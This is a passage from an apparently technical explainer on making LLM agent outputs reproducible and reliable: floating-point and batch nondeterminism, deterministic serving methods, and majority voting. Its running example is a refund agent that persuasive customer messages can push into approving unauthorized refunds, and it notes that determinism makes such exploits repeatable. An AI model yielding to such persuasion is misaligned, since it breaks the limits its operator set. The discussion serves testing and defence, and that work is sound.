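Google (2026) deprecated all three settings on July 21. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error instead. An error is safer for a company that must enforce a refund limit, because if the setting is ignored, old code that sets the temperature to zero keeps running and the company may wrongly believe it has greedy decoding.

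Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. This may well help, but it only changes the logits, so sampling can still produce output that breaks a commitment.

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines have full control over how it picks tokens, but they may not have that control when they use the same model through its developer's service. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, does not let users of its hosted service change the temperature or top-p for Kimi K2.6. Its older moonshot-v1 models had a default temperature of 0.

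### Whether a single output hides the risk

Joshi and colleagues oppose making deterministic output the default, even where it is available. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over outputs, and that reducing it to one output per prompt hides how the model behaves. On safety, they argue that tests with deterministic decoding underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous outputs that appear only when someone samples many times. They add that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once found.

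The ordinary refund request illustrates the hidden tail. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses the request every time the company tests it, so the tests never reveal the 0.3% chance of approval under sampling. This would badly mislead a company that serves customers with sampling. If the company also serves customers with greedy decoding, however, the approval is outside the support for that exact prompt, and the tests correctly show what customers who send it will get.

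Some of the evidence that Joshi and colleagues report is more about changes to the prompt than about randomness. They write that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts have substantial failure rates on paraphrased, reordered or noisy versions, and that dangerous outputs appear only when testers vary both the samples and the prompts. But a greedy test on the same altered prompts would also catch every dangerous output that had become the greedy one. Testers would have to keep the prompts fixed and change only the decoding to measure how much risk determinism itself hides.

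The point about exploits is correct for the persuasive request, which succeeds about half the time under sampling and every time under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding can also block weaker exploits. When the model is choosing between two tokens, a message that gets an approval in 10% of samples never gets one under greedy decoding. Failures are also repeatable, so engineers can reproduce a problem and check a fix from one customer's report.

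Joshi and colleagues instead favor what they call semantic stability, in which safety and constraints hold under sampling even though the wording varies. That would be enough for a refund limit, but plain sampling can't guarantee it in every response.

A company can also serve customers with greedy decoding but test by sampling many answers to each prompt. If 30% of the samples approve the refund, greedy decoding still refuses in the two-token case, but a slightly more persuasive message might make it approve. Greedy tests alone would not distinguish this prompt from one where the probability of approval is one in a million.

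With an open-weight model, the company can get similar information from the logits. The logit of "refuse" minus that of "approve" is ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8, for the ordinary request and about −0.08 for the persuasive one. The agent's software could send a manager every request with a difference below 3, including the persuasive one and others close to the boundary.

The logit check is less informative for a reasoning model. By the time the model reaches the decision, its written reasoning may have nearly determined the answer, so the logit difference can be large even if another line of reasoning would have led to the opposite decision. Sampling whole answers, including the reasoning, would reveal this. Users cannot run the logit check on OpenAI's models while reasoning is on, because they cannot request token probabilities in that mode.

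## Why identical requests still get different answers

Even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, the refund agent may give different answers to exactly the same conversation when it runs on an ordinary server. In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). The model wrote 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

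All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The prompt, weights and settings were the same each time, but the order in which the server added numbers varied.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

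Take a computer that keeps three significant digits, and let the logit of "approve" be the sum of 12, 0.04, 0.04 and −4. Adding the numbers from left to right gives

12.0 + 0.04 → 12.0, then 12.0 + 0.04 → 12.0, then 12.0 − 4.00 = 8.00

because 12.04 rounds back to 12.0 both times. Adding them in pairs gives

12.0 + 0.04 → 12.0 and 0.04 − 4.00 = −3.96, then 12.0 − 3.96 = 8.04

If the logit of "refuse" is 8.02, the agent refuses the refund when the rounded logit of "approve" is below 8.02 and approves it when the rounded logit is above. The exact logit of "approve" is 8.08, so the agent would also approve the refund if the arithmetic were exact. Rounding doesn't tend to favor the token that keeps the commitment.

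Language models often run in bfloat16, a number format that stores seven binary digits after the leading 1. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are therefore 2³/2⁷ = 0.0625 apart. A logit in that range cannot change by less than 0.0625, and small errors from many earlier sums in the network can add up to a change of that size or larger.

### How other customers change the sum

Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware, which is usually a GPU, a chip with many processor cores. The small programs that run on a GPU, called kernels, divide their sums among the cores differently depending on the size of the batch.

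*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the request runs alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, each core has enough work to take whole sums, so one core adds a, b, c and d from left to right. With the numbers above, the agent would approve the refund on a quiet server and refuse it on a busier one.

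A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch. Many standard kernels are not. The customer cannot see or control who else is using the server, so the resulting differences look random.

If a server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would produce the same outputs. An engineer who reruns one customer's message on an idle test machine may therefore see perfect consistency that customers do not get. People often attribute the differences to parallel threads: GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its part to a shared total as it finishes. Rounding does make the total depend on the order of addition, and some GPU operations do work this way. But Thinking Machines points out that the computation that produces a language model's output normally uses none of these operations, and that repeating one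 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time.

Larger batches and longer texts do not always cause more divergence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed only in a batch of eight, starting at token 58, and stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found a similar pattern in the logits of a model with half a billion parameters. For texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed the gap between the top two logits, but for texts of 256 tokens, batching changed it at more than half of the steps. A company that tested only with 512-token texts could wrongly conclude that its server was deterministic.

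### From a rounding error to a different decision

A rounding difference changes the output only when the top two tokens are almost tied. If no logit moves by more than ε, the top token's logit can fall by at most ε and the second token's can rise by at most ε, so their order can reverse only when the gap between them is at most 2ε.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked where such reversals, or flips, occur. They ran the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32, using float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16. The top token flipped at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Every flip happened where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, and only 4.3% of steps had gaps that small. Running the texts one at a time again produced no flips, which rules out random variation between runs as the cause.

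In bfloat16 the errors were eight times as large, as expected with three fewer binary digits, and flips occurred at wider gaps. In the persuasive refund request from the discussion of greedy decoding, "approve" led "refuse" by about 0.08, and greedy decoding approved every time. But 0.08 is little more than one bfloat16 step for scores of that size, so a model on a real server might refuse the same message at some times of day. The ordinary request, with a gap of 5.8 in favor of refusing, is much less likely to flip directly.

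A commitment is less safe if the agent writes a long text before deciding, because an early flip, where the model picks a different token, can change everything after it. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At a rate of 0.5%, with independent flips, a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated on a busy server. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs diverged almost immediately.

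Most flips probably change only the wording, as with Feynman's birthplace, but some affect results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which the accuracy of greedy answers to competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings. The reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem, within about the first 100 tokens.

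More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips in 32,640 steps with float32, which has 13 more binary digits than float16 and needs roughly twice the memory and computation. They call using float32 a valid way to get determinism, but small errors remained, and a close enough tie would still flip. By the rule of three, seeing no flips in that many steps is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 11,000 steps.

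Using float32 only for the final layer takes less compute but is less effective. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, recomputed that layer in float32 when the top tokens were close, to make bfloat16 and float16 outputs agree. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of outputs that matched exactly by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the delay. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

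### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines removed the dependence on the batch by rewriting the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires summing their squares. The new kernel computes each token's whole sum on a single core, whatever the batch size. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

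In matrix multiplication, the output is a table of sums, and each core computes one block of it from start to finish. Standard kernels divide the work differently for small batches. The new kernel divides it the same way for every batch size and runs about 20% slower than the GPU maker's own software. Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss of speed, up to 63%, with these kernels on their hardware.

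Attention was the hardest operation to make consistent. It combines each new token with all the earlier ones, whose intermediate results the server keeps in a cache. If the kernel handles the cached tokens separately from the new ones, the order of the sum depends on how many tokens were already in the cache. The fix is to write the new results into the cache first and then treat all the tokens alike. Standard kernels also split a long sum into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the GPU is. For 1,000 cached tokens, a kernel might use four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 the next. The new kernel uses a fixed piece size, so the same 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

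With all three changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, the changes increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* says that vLLM's mode may also reduce performance.

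SGLang's mode also works at temperatures above zero, because each request can carry a seed, a number that fixes its random draws. A company can therefore make an agent's behavior reproducible without greedy decoding. If the agent approves a $400 refund with one seed, it will always approve it given the same seed and conversation, but it may refuse with another seed.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

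Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even when only a few need reproducible answers. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests with one that needed determinism. SGLang's deterministic mode produced 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when all 11 ran normally.

LLM-42, their alternative, produced 911. It first generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then replays a short window of them in a separate pass that always handles a fixed number of tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order. Suppose the fast kernels generate three tokens and the replay matches only the first. LLM-42 keeps that token, takes the second from the replay, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the cached results with those from the replay, because small errors in the cache could change a later token. The customer sees only tokens that pass this check. The check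 tests only whether a token is reproducible, so a reproducible approval of an unauthorized refund also passes.

How well this works depends on how often the two passes disagree. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% of tokens when every request needed determinism, using a model with 8 billion parameters. When Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 on other models, it discarded 18% of the fast path's tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some parts of the network. They suggest that a tiny error can change which parts a token goes through, so the two passes perform different computations. They also found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed determinism.

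Chu and colleagues' system, MarginGate, saves work by replaying a step only when the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B, it replayed 19% of steps and increased the running time by 29%, compared with 65% for LLM-42. But they set the threshold to the smallest value that reproduced every answer on a set of mathematics problems, so it may miss flips on other prompts. That value ranged from 1 for the smallest Llama model to 16 for a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

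CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, controls the size of the batch instead of changing most of the kernels. With many standard kernels, a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt on its own and then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also changes the few operations whose results depend on a request's place in the batch.

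Their proof works one token at a time. If two runs have the same text and cache before a step, the fixed batch size gives them the same logits, so they choose the same token and start the next step with the same text and cache. The proof supports the guarantee better than their test does. The test compared 32 prompts on each of three models but generated at most eight tokens per prompt, and the Feynman answers did not diverge until token 103.

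CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It performs poorly when the server has few requests, because most of the batch is then padding. In a test with one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

None of these methods ensures the same answer when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often do not fit on one GPU, so a server splits their matrices across several and adds up the partial results. Using four GPUs instead of two changes the order of that addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by always adding in the same tree of pairs:

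((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

When a sum is arranged as a fixed tree of additions, two GPUs can each compute one half, and four can each compute one of the inner pairs, without changing the order of additions. In tests of Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds under 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size, each competition problem received an average of 12 different answers with ordinary kernels, 7.9 with batch-invariant kernels, and exactly one with batch-invariant kernels and the tree.

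The table gives rough costs. The tests used different models and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 62% more time | Most requests do not need determinism |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slowdown on average | Most requests do not need determinism |
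| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second with one deterministic request in 11 | Most requests need determinism |
| CoRun | 33 ms per generation step instead of 19 ms | Few requests are active |
| Batch-invariant kernels plus a fixed tree | 22% to 63% more time | The number of GPUs never changes |

LLM-42's approach is appealing for the refund agent because the company could request determinism only for conversations in which the agent can spend money.

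### What deterministic modes miss

Besides varying the batch, a server may process a long prompt in one pass or in pieces, and it may reuse cached results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the system as a whole, with a fixed model and deployment, including the number formats, software and hardware. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, including any seed, produce sequences of logits and tokens that match bit for bit up to the end of the shorter one.

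In September 2026 they tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard, each with two versions of the attention kernel, FA3 and Triton. Three of the four combinations matched in every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The table shows how many comparisons gave identical logits for Gemma3-4B.

| Mode and kernel | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in pieces (of 90) | Text as prompt or as output (of 384) | Cache reused (of 14) |
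|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

One cause is how Gemma handles long texts. Some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and whether the FA3 kernel applies that window depends on the longest text in the batch. Applying the window also changes how the kernel divides up the attention sum, so a long conversation with one customer can change the logits for another customer in the same batch.

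These differences are in logits, and most would not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also say the mismatches need not be bugs, since the modes may not have been designed to cover every case. But the mismatches show that a deterministic setting that works for one model may not work for another.

An auditor might feed a logged conversation back into the model as a prompt to compute how probable each of the agent's words was. With FA3, the logits computed this way would match those from the original generation in only five of 384 cases for Gemma3-4B.

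Vosti, the researchers' engine, uses fixed kernels and comes with a proof in two parts. The first part covers the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It shows that the logits at each step depend only on the request's own text so far. The key step is proving that, after every operation, each cached result still equals what the model would get by processing the same text from scratch. The second part covers the kernels. For each one, an automatic checker compares two runs that differ in batch size or layout, and proves that they perform the same operations on the same numbers in the same order.

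The proof assumes that several things are correct, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the GPU, the checker's translation of the kernels, and the link between the two parts. It also assumes that no number in the attention computation overflows to infinity, which Vosti does not check while running. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models such as the one in the Feynman experiment. It generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a test of long sessions.

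An engine that always returned the same meaningless token would also satisfy the definition.

### Training a model to avoid near ties

All these methods change how a server runs the model. In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model so that near ties would be rarer. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the gap between these two logits is smaller than the margin m. This margin is twice the size of a nearly worst-case error, measured as the level that 99.9% of errors stay below.

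When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics problems with the penalty, 38.1% of its answers differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32, compared with 53.8% when it was trained without the penalty. It also solved fewer problems with the penalty, 33.1% compared with 35.9%.

The penalty did not improve the worst case. The widest gap at which a flip occurred was 0.5 without the penalty and 0.625 with it, and one flip occurred at 0.875 when the margin was smaller. The penalty discourages small gaps but does not rule them out, and it does not reduce the rounding errors. A server that must give identical answers would still have to replay steps with gaps as wide as before. The benefit also did not carry over to programming problems.

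These results come from very small models. The researchers could not train a model with more than about half a billion parameters on their hardware, so the effect on a model that a company would trust with refunds is unknown.

This method can also reinforce broken commitments, because its penalty widens the gap between the model's top two tokens, whichever is correct. If the agent slightly prefers to approve an unauthorized refund, training on that case could make the approval more stable.

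### Reproducing a breach

Greedy decoding on an ordinary server does not quite give one output per input, because the output also depends on the batch and other server conditions. If y(x, b) is the output for input x under conditions b, the violation probability is

v(x) = Σ P(b) · B(x, y(x, b)), summed over all conditions b

and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One run is enough to test a message only if the system also meets Vosti's definition, so that b no longer matters.

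Making a server deterministic does not make a breach less likely on average. Imagine 1,000 different messages, each of which gets an unauthorized refund in half of all server conditions. If each customer sends one of them, an ordinary server approves about 500 refunds. A deterministic server always gives the same message the same answer. Since rounding does not favor refusals, we should expect about 500 of the messages to get a refund every time and the rest never to get one.

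A deterministic system does help the company investigate why its agent approved a refund, which the logs don't record. An engineer can replay the conversation without the customer's claim that a manager had agreed, and see whether the agent now refuses. On an ordinary server, a different answer might come from the edit or from the other requests in the batch. Determinism also lets the engineer check that a logged output came from the model.

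To replay the agent's run, the company needs the saved conversation, the same weights, the same software and kernel settings, the same type of GPU, and the same seed if the agent used sampling. Most of the methods above also need the same number of GPUs. The replay must use recorded results from the agent's tools, because the customer's account will have changed since the refund.

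## Sampling several answers and voting

Voting makes use of the randomness in a model's answers, which greedy decoding and deterministic servers remove. The refund agent could work through the same request five times and act on the majority decision, so one mistaken approval would no longer be enough to send a customer $400.

### From several samples to one decision

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced this method, self-consistency, for questions that a model answers by first writing out its reasoning. The system samples n complete responses to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning. It keeps only the final answers, such as numbers or option letters, which a program can compare. It then returns the most common answer. Many systems also decline to answer when too few samples agree.

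Each run of the refund agent would have to stop at a proposal, such as "refuse" or "approve $400", because five runs with a working refund tool could pay the customer five times.

Counting decisions instead of words fixes one weakness of greedy decoding. In an earlier example, 60% of sampled answers were refusals, but greedy decoding picked "Approved" because the refusals were split between two opening words. A vote counts all the refusals together, so with 101 samples the majority decision is a refusal about 98% of the time.

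Some later systems stop sampling as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, which saves calls on easy questions. Others give more weight to answers in which the model seems confident, but this has helped little. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared seven weighted methods with a plain majority vote on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was reliably better than the plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

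### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose that each of n answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that n is odd. The probability that more than half of them are right is

Σ C(n,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n

With p = 0.9 and n = 5, the probabilities of five, four and three right answers are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which add up to 99.1%. A majority vote over five samples therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.9%. If p is 0.4 and there are only two possible answers, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. As n grows, the vote almost always returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right.

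The two refund requests from the discussion of greedy decoding show both effects. The agent approves the ordinary request in 0.3% of samples, and a majority vote of five approves it about once in 3.7 million votes. The agent approves the persuasive request in 52% of samples, and a majority vote approves it 54% of the time with five samples, 66% with 101, and about 90% with 1,001. If one request in 1,000 is persuasive and the rest are ordinary, a majority vote of five breaks the limit in about 0.05% of cases, compared with 0.35% for single samples and 0.1% for greedy decoding. Voting can therefore do well by the average standard while slightly raising the failure rate on inputs where it was already high. It also never meets the support standard, because all five samples could be approvals.

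On hard questions, voting can make a right answer less likely for most inputs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because a few questions improved a great deal. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 nano. On a group of questions that single samples got right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points.

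### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when, on every input, the model gives the right answer much more often than any other. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system around this condition and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models that tried to solve the puzzle in one go failed beyond five or six disks.

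The system made a separate model call for every move. Each call received the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

For each move, the system kept sampling replies until one answer had k more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A long reply was usually a sign that the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

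The chance that such a vote picks the right move has a simple formula if the right answer, with probability p, faces a single wrong one, with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) · (1 − p)^j. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, which has probability p^j · (1 − p)^(j+k). Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the overall odds of a right result are also (p/(1 − p))^k to one, and

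P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p = 0.99, so (1 − p)/p = 1/99. With k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps, which leaves only a 34% chance of getting through this puzzle's 1,048,575 steps without an error. With k = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run is 98.9%. Raising k by one makes errors 99 times rarer, so the k that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length.

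Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Its error rate per step was well below 1%. By the formula, k = 3 gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if that rate is below about 0.36%. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained a procedure that always works, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position had exactly one correct next move, and a program could check whether two replies matched exactly. The model could work from the current position of the disks, so no call depended on a long history. Because the steps were about equally easy and the researchers knew all the right answers, they could measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run.

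The vote nearly failed at step 10,241, where the model often mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and it took 18 replies to reach a decision. If the mistake had been more common than the right answer at that step, a larger k would have made failure more likely, and one wrong move would have made the whole run fail.

Refund requests have few of these features. Customers choose the inputs, and nobody can measure p for every message in advance. The agent refuses the persuasive request in 48% of samples, but a vote with k = 3 refuses it 44% of the time, and a vote with k = 10 only 31%.

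### Mistakes that repeat

The 99.1% figure for a majority of five assumes that the model is right 90% of the time on every question. A model that is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth has the same average, but voting leaves its accuracy at 90%. Its samples on each question are still independent, but on the tenth question they are drawn from a distribution that contains only the wrong answer.

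Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such cases are. They called a mistake self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. In tests of Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples also failed to reveal them. A detector based on disagreement was given one right and one wrong answer by Llama-3.1-8B to science questions. It picked out the wrong one 88% of the time if the mistake was inconsistent, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, if it was self-consistent.

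Agents that use tools repeat their mistakes too. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required finding and combining facts from several texts. A model counted as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs. On the 36 hardest questions, models were consistent in 61 cases, and the grading program marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The majority answer was therefore actually wrong in about 60% of the 61 cases.

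Over all 200 questions, consistent results were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, so consistency isn't a bad sign in general. The hard questions were those that the four models mostly got wrong, so a high share of wrong answers on them was to be expected. But voting had little left to correct. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, whereas self-consistency had originally gained 5 to 17 points on questions that models answered without tools. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which can commit an agent to a wrong course.

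Better models may leave even less for voting to correct. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose each cloud software failure three times. Agents that could query the data succeeded in some attempts but not others on 32% to 36% of cases with GPT-6 Luna, and on 7% to 8% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, so Sol did better mostly by repeating its successes. Most of its failures must also have been on cases it failed all three times.

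Reasoning also makes mistakes more alike. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off while keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. The overall harm to voting was small, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average.

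Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, so that an unlucky wording affects only one vote. This might help when two answers are nearly tied and a typo or an added phrase can decide between them. It would not help an agent that breaks its promises under every wording, like the game-playing models that still broke promises after a vote over five runs.

### Mistakes that different models share

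Another remedy is to let different models vote. Engineers tried this with ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight of the 27 failed together, which would be practically impossible if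 such reliable programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working alone still make the same mistakes there.

Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents the same anti-missile specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs. The programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

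Language models share mistakes when they answer questions, too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies.

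Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful figure. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent mistake. The two findings are compatible because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with just three wrong options to choose from, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model got right, and the models could write any answer. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's consistent mistakes, especially if it is the better model.

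Adding weaker models to a vote can lower its accuracy, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but majority voting could not identify which one.

Voting also can't help on questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a share β of the questions, no rule that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, estimated β for 67 models on competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A program graded the answers by matching them to a key, so on some of the 17 problems,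 models may have given right answers in an unexpected form.

### Declining when the samples disagree

When samples disagree, the system can also decline to act. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. A stopped train is safe, so nobody had to work out which program was right.

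The refund agent's safe default is to refuse a refund or pass it to a manager, so the company could let the agent approve a refund only if all five samples approve it. For the persuasive request, this lowers the chance of a breach from 52% to 0.52⁵, or 3.8%, whereas a majority vote would raise it. For the ordinary request, the chance falls to about one in four trillion. The rule also delays some legitimate refunds. If the agent approves a proper 50-dollar refund in 95% of samples, all five samples approve it only 77% of the time, and a manager has to handle the rest.

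This protection disappears when the model makes the same mistake consistently. A message that is approved in 99% of samples still passes the five-sample test 95% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports results from a graduate course whose participants drew 50 samples per question from several OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, 28% of such answers were wrong. These models are old, and the participants wrote their own prompts, but a smaller rerun with fixed prompts again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate. Catching a unanimous mistake requires a checker that evaluates the proposed answer itself.

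On Mehta's easier questions, declining to answer worked much better than voting. When the system answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models, but the system answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained barely a percentage point because its runs often agreed on wrong answers.

Declining to answer can break a performance commitment. If the agent has promised to file a claim today and its samples disagree about how, declining leaves the claim unfiled. Handing the case to a colleague can still keep the promise if someone is on duty and files the claim before the day ends. A company whose agent declines 40% of its cases would need a lot of staff to handle them.

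The company could also reverse the rule for promises and file the claim if at least one of five samples proposes it. If each sample proposes filing 90% of the time, all five leave it out only once in 100,000 cases. But the agent would also act on a single mistaken proposal, such as one to file a claim the customer had already withdrawn, so the rule suits actions that are easy to undo.

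## Restricting which tokens can be produced

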